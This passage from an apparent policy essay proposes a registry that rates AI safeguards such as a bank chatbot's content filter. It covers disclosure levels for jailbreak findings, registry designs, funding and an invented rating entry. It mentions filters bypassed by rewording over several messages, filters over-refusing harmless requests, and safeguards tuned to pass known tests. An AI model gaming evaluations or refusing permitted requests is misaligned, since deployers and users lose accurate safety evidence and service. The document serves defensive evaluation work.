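A registry of AI safeguards could use the same 90-day timetable, but it should keep the working prompts private because some weaknesses will not be fixed by the deadline. It should publish the failure rate and a general description of the attack at that point, so that deployers know about the weakness in the filter they rely on.

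#### The disclosure ladder

The epistemic code that Navaie proposed in July 2026 has a "disclosure ladder" with four levels. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Level | What researchers release | Example for the bank's filter |
|---|---|---|
| L0: public | Code, data, test methods and overall results | Numbers of harmful answers with and without the filter |
| L1: public with redactions | The same, without details that would help an attacker | "Rewording over several messages", with the wording removed |
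| L2: controlled access | Sensitive material, for approved outsiders only | Another laboratory receives the prompts and repeats the test |
| L3: delayed release | A notice and the reason now, the material later | "Bypass found on 3 June; details after a fix" |

A single entry could use all four levels for different parts of a test. Delayed material may eventually become public while controlled material does not, so the levels don't run strictly from open to secret.

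A committee would decide what to withhold. It would include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and an outside expert. The committee would have to state who might misuse the material, how they might do it, and how likely and serious the harm would be. It would also have to state whether a milder restriction would be enough, which level of restriction applies and when to reconsider the decision. A public log would list the type of material withheld and the names of those who signed the decision. If someone challenged the decision, a second committee would review it, and at least half its members would be new to the case.

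These rules make it harder to use security as an excuse for hiding a bad result. But the lead researcher, who has an interest in the decision, would sit on the first committee. A registry should let the researcher and the vendor give evidence but not vote. Navaie presents the code as a proposal that still needs trials, so nobody knows how well these committees would work.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) describes a collection of AI agent failures that already limits its records to short excerpts and leaves out new attack code. Each record has a confidence label and a history of corrections. According to the paper, these measures reduce the risk of misuse but don't eliminate it.

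With limits like these, publishing overall results and side effects probably helps defenders more than attackers, while publishing working prompts probably helps attackers more. For safeguards against biological or chemical weapons, even the results for each type of attack may have to stay at L2.

### Users will act on what they read

Giving English schools access to evidence did not detectably improve pupils' results, and US cities often ignored the findings of their own trials. Nothing suggests banks would behave better. The best reply is that a registry could give procurement officers answers to questions they already have to ask, but no one has tested this with AI deployers.

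Automated researchers may be more likely to read a registry. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum where agents shared results, the agents achieved 17.1 per cent of the possible safety improvement, down from 23.3 per cent. Removing the initial review of earlier research reduced the share from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent. Each comparison used only one run, so the differences could be due to chance.

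A record of failures would be especially useful to such systems. Chauhan gives the example of "ego depletion", the theory that using self-control leaves people with less of it. A large replication found little support for the theory, but an AI system that read only the earlier papers could still recommend treatments based on it. An AI agent working on safeguards could likewise recommend a defence that had already failed. Recording failures would therefore make the registry useful to safeguard developers, even if buyers never look at it.

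### Three possible designs

A registry could list whatever evidence people submit, employ reviewers to rate selected safeguards, or require companies to register every test that a law or contract covers.

| | List of submitted evidence | Curated clearinghouse | Compulsory study register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low | High, because experts review each test | Low for the registry, higher for companies and enforcers |
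| Independence | Low, because vendors choose what to send | High, if the funding is secure | Moderate, because vendors test but cannot choose which results to report |
| Coverage | Wide, but mostly successes | Narrow | Wide, but only where the rule applies |
| Gaming | Selective or invented results | Training a safeguard to pass known tests | Secret trial runs before registration |
| Speed | Days | Months | Days to register, then a deadline for results |

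A list of submitted evidence would be the easiest kind of registry to start, but also the easiest to corrupt. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company JFrog examined 55 reported software flaws from a single online source and found that AI had invented 54 of them, yet they had reached the US government's official database. A vendor of AI safeguards would have an even stronger reason to submit false results, because they could help sell its product. The list should therefore accept only tests that include the answers and scores, so that others can check them.

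A curated clearinghouse would produce the most trustworthy ratings, but it could develop the same backlog as the vulnerability database. A compulsory register would expose the most failures, but it needs an authority that can punish companies for ignoring it. The bank also couldn't use the register to judge whether a test was any good.

The best design would probably combine the three. Vendors would register every test they intend to cite to customers, and post the results in a standard form within a set time. The registry would publish the results immediately with the label "not reviewed". Reviewers would then focus on widely used safeguards and any that showed signs of harm. Until a law required registration, large customers could make it a condition of their contracts.

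Random checks would make it riskier for vendors to submit false entries. Navaie proposes a lottery to choose which safety claims an independent team must verify, so that vendors cannot steer reviewers towards their best work. If the registry checked one entry in ten, the chance of checking at least one of a vendor's ten false entries would be 65 per cent (1 − 0.9^10).

### Money, appeals and expiry

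A fee for each rating would give the registry a reason to please vendors. Government funding avoids that problem but can disappear. The vulnerability database lost support from one agency in 2024, and the CVE programme nearly collapsed the following year, when its federal contract was about to expire.

A levy on all vendors above a certain size would be safer, provided the amount did not depend on their ratings. The registry, not the vendors, would choose the testers and pay them from the levy. Research funders could contribute too. Navaie suggests that they spend 5 to 10 per cent of their safety research budgets on trying to disprove important claims.

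Testers and reviewers should disclose their financial ties and stay out of cases that involve a recent employer or client. Brundage and colleagues recommend similar rules for AI auditors, including a waiting period when people move between auditing and the industry. They also want standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

Vendors need a way to correct mistakes without being able to delay bad news. The registry could send every draft entry to the vendor, whether favourable or not, and allow 14 days for factual corrections. If the vendor then appealed, the registry would publish the entry marked "disputed" while a new panel considered the appeal. Deployers and users should also be able to appeal, since an overly generous rating harms them rather than the vendor.

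Each rating should lapse when the filter or the chatbot's model changes. It should also expire after a fixed period, perhaps six months, because attackers improve even when the filter stays the same. The registry could retest a filter within days of a new model's release. Ratings for safeguards added through training would probably stay lapsed for longer, because retesting them costs more.

### A model entry

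Everything in the entry below is invented, including the product.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Safeguard | Tellergate 2.3, a filter for customers' messages, on its standard setting |
| System tested | A bank's customer-service chatbot running Model K 4.1 |
| Threat model | Customers with no technical skill who want help with payment fraud |
| Not tested | Skilled attackers; use alongside a separate monitor |
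| Preregistration | 4 May 2026, with all outcomes and limits named |
| Test 1: single requests | 80 harmful answers to 4,000 requests without the filter, 32 to 4,000 with it. Fall of 1.2 points (95% interval 0.7 to 1.7) |
| Test 2: up to ten attempts | 90 of 500 simulated customers succeeded without the filter, 84 of 500 with it. Null result (interval from a fall of 5.9 points to a rise of 3.5) |
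| Adverse effect: over-refusal | Harmless requests refused rose from 20 to 120 in 10,000 |
| Adverse effect: unequal burden | With the filter, 3.0% of harmless requests in Spanish refused, 1.0% in English |
| Adverse effect: stolen cards | 9 of 600 reports blocked (1.5%), against a limit of 0.5% |
| Adverse effect: delay | 0.3 seconds per answer |
| Other tests disclosed | 14 by the vendor on this version: 11 favourable, 3 null |
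| Conflicts of interest | Registry paid the laboratory, which had advised the vendor in 2024 |
| Withheld material | Prompts at L2. One bypass at L3, with a general description due by 18 August 2026 |
| Appeal | Vendor disputed four scores; a new panel changed one, and the figures include the change |
| Rating | Single requests: effective. Repeated attempts: uncertain. Stolen-card reports: warning |
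| Expiry | 22 November 2026, or any change to the filter, its settings or the model |

The bank could decide to use this filter and send any message that mentions a stolen card straight to its staff. It could not have made that decision from a single overall grade. It would also know that the filter might do little against a customer who keeps trying, and that finding out would take a larger test.

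### The case against a registry

Vendors may turn ratings into advertisements. The maker of Tellergate could print "rated effective" on its website and leave out the warning about stolen cards. The registry could forbid vendors from quoting only part of a rating, but it would have to catch violations, and many buyers would see the advertisement without seeing the registry entry. A vendor whose filter had no rating could still advertise it as "listed".

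Ratings would also favour safeguards that are easy to test. A filter can be tested thousands of times in an afternoon. A company's willingness to delay an unsafe product may matter more, but there is no obvious way to score it. Chen and colleagues point out that automated researchers have nothing to optimise when a problem is too new or rare to have a benchmark. If budgets followed ratings, money could move away from these problems. A registry can list them as untested, but such a listing is unlikely to attract as much attention as a good grade.

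The most serious objection is that the safety of a system depends on how its parts work together. Suppose the bank's filter and monitor each miss 10 per cent of harmful requests. If they make mistakes independently, 1 per cent of harmful requests will get past both, but if they miss the same requests, 10 per cent will. The bank could not tell which was the case from separate ratings of the filter and the monitor, however accurate.

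Brundage and colleagues describe similar mistakes at AI developers. An auditor may examine a company's best-known model and overlook a riskier internal one. A company may protect its public service well but store the model carelessly, so a thief could run it without any safeguards. They therefore recommend judging the company as a whole.

One alternative to a registry is a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. In its safety case, the bank would have to explain how fraud might happen, which safeguard should stop it at each step, and what would happen if that safeguard failed. Another is an independent audit of such claims. Either could reveal that the filter and the monitor share a weakness.

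Neither safety cases nor audits remove the need for test results. A safety case that relied on a vendor's claims about its filter would be no stronger than those claims. Audits are slow and expensive. Even the most basic level that Brundage and colleagues propose typically takes a few weeks to a few months for one system, and the two most thorough levels are not yet feasible. But auditors at the basic level could test a system with the developer's safety filters on and off, which is the comparison a registry needs.

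If money is short, the choice between an audit and a registry should depend on the possible harm and the number of buyers. An audit should come first for a developer whose model could help someone build a biological weapon, because one overlooked weakness could matter more than any number of good ratings. A registry would be the better investment when thousands of companies are choosing among the same few filters, since none of them could afford to audit every vendor.
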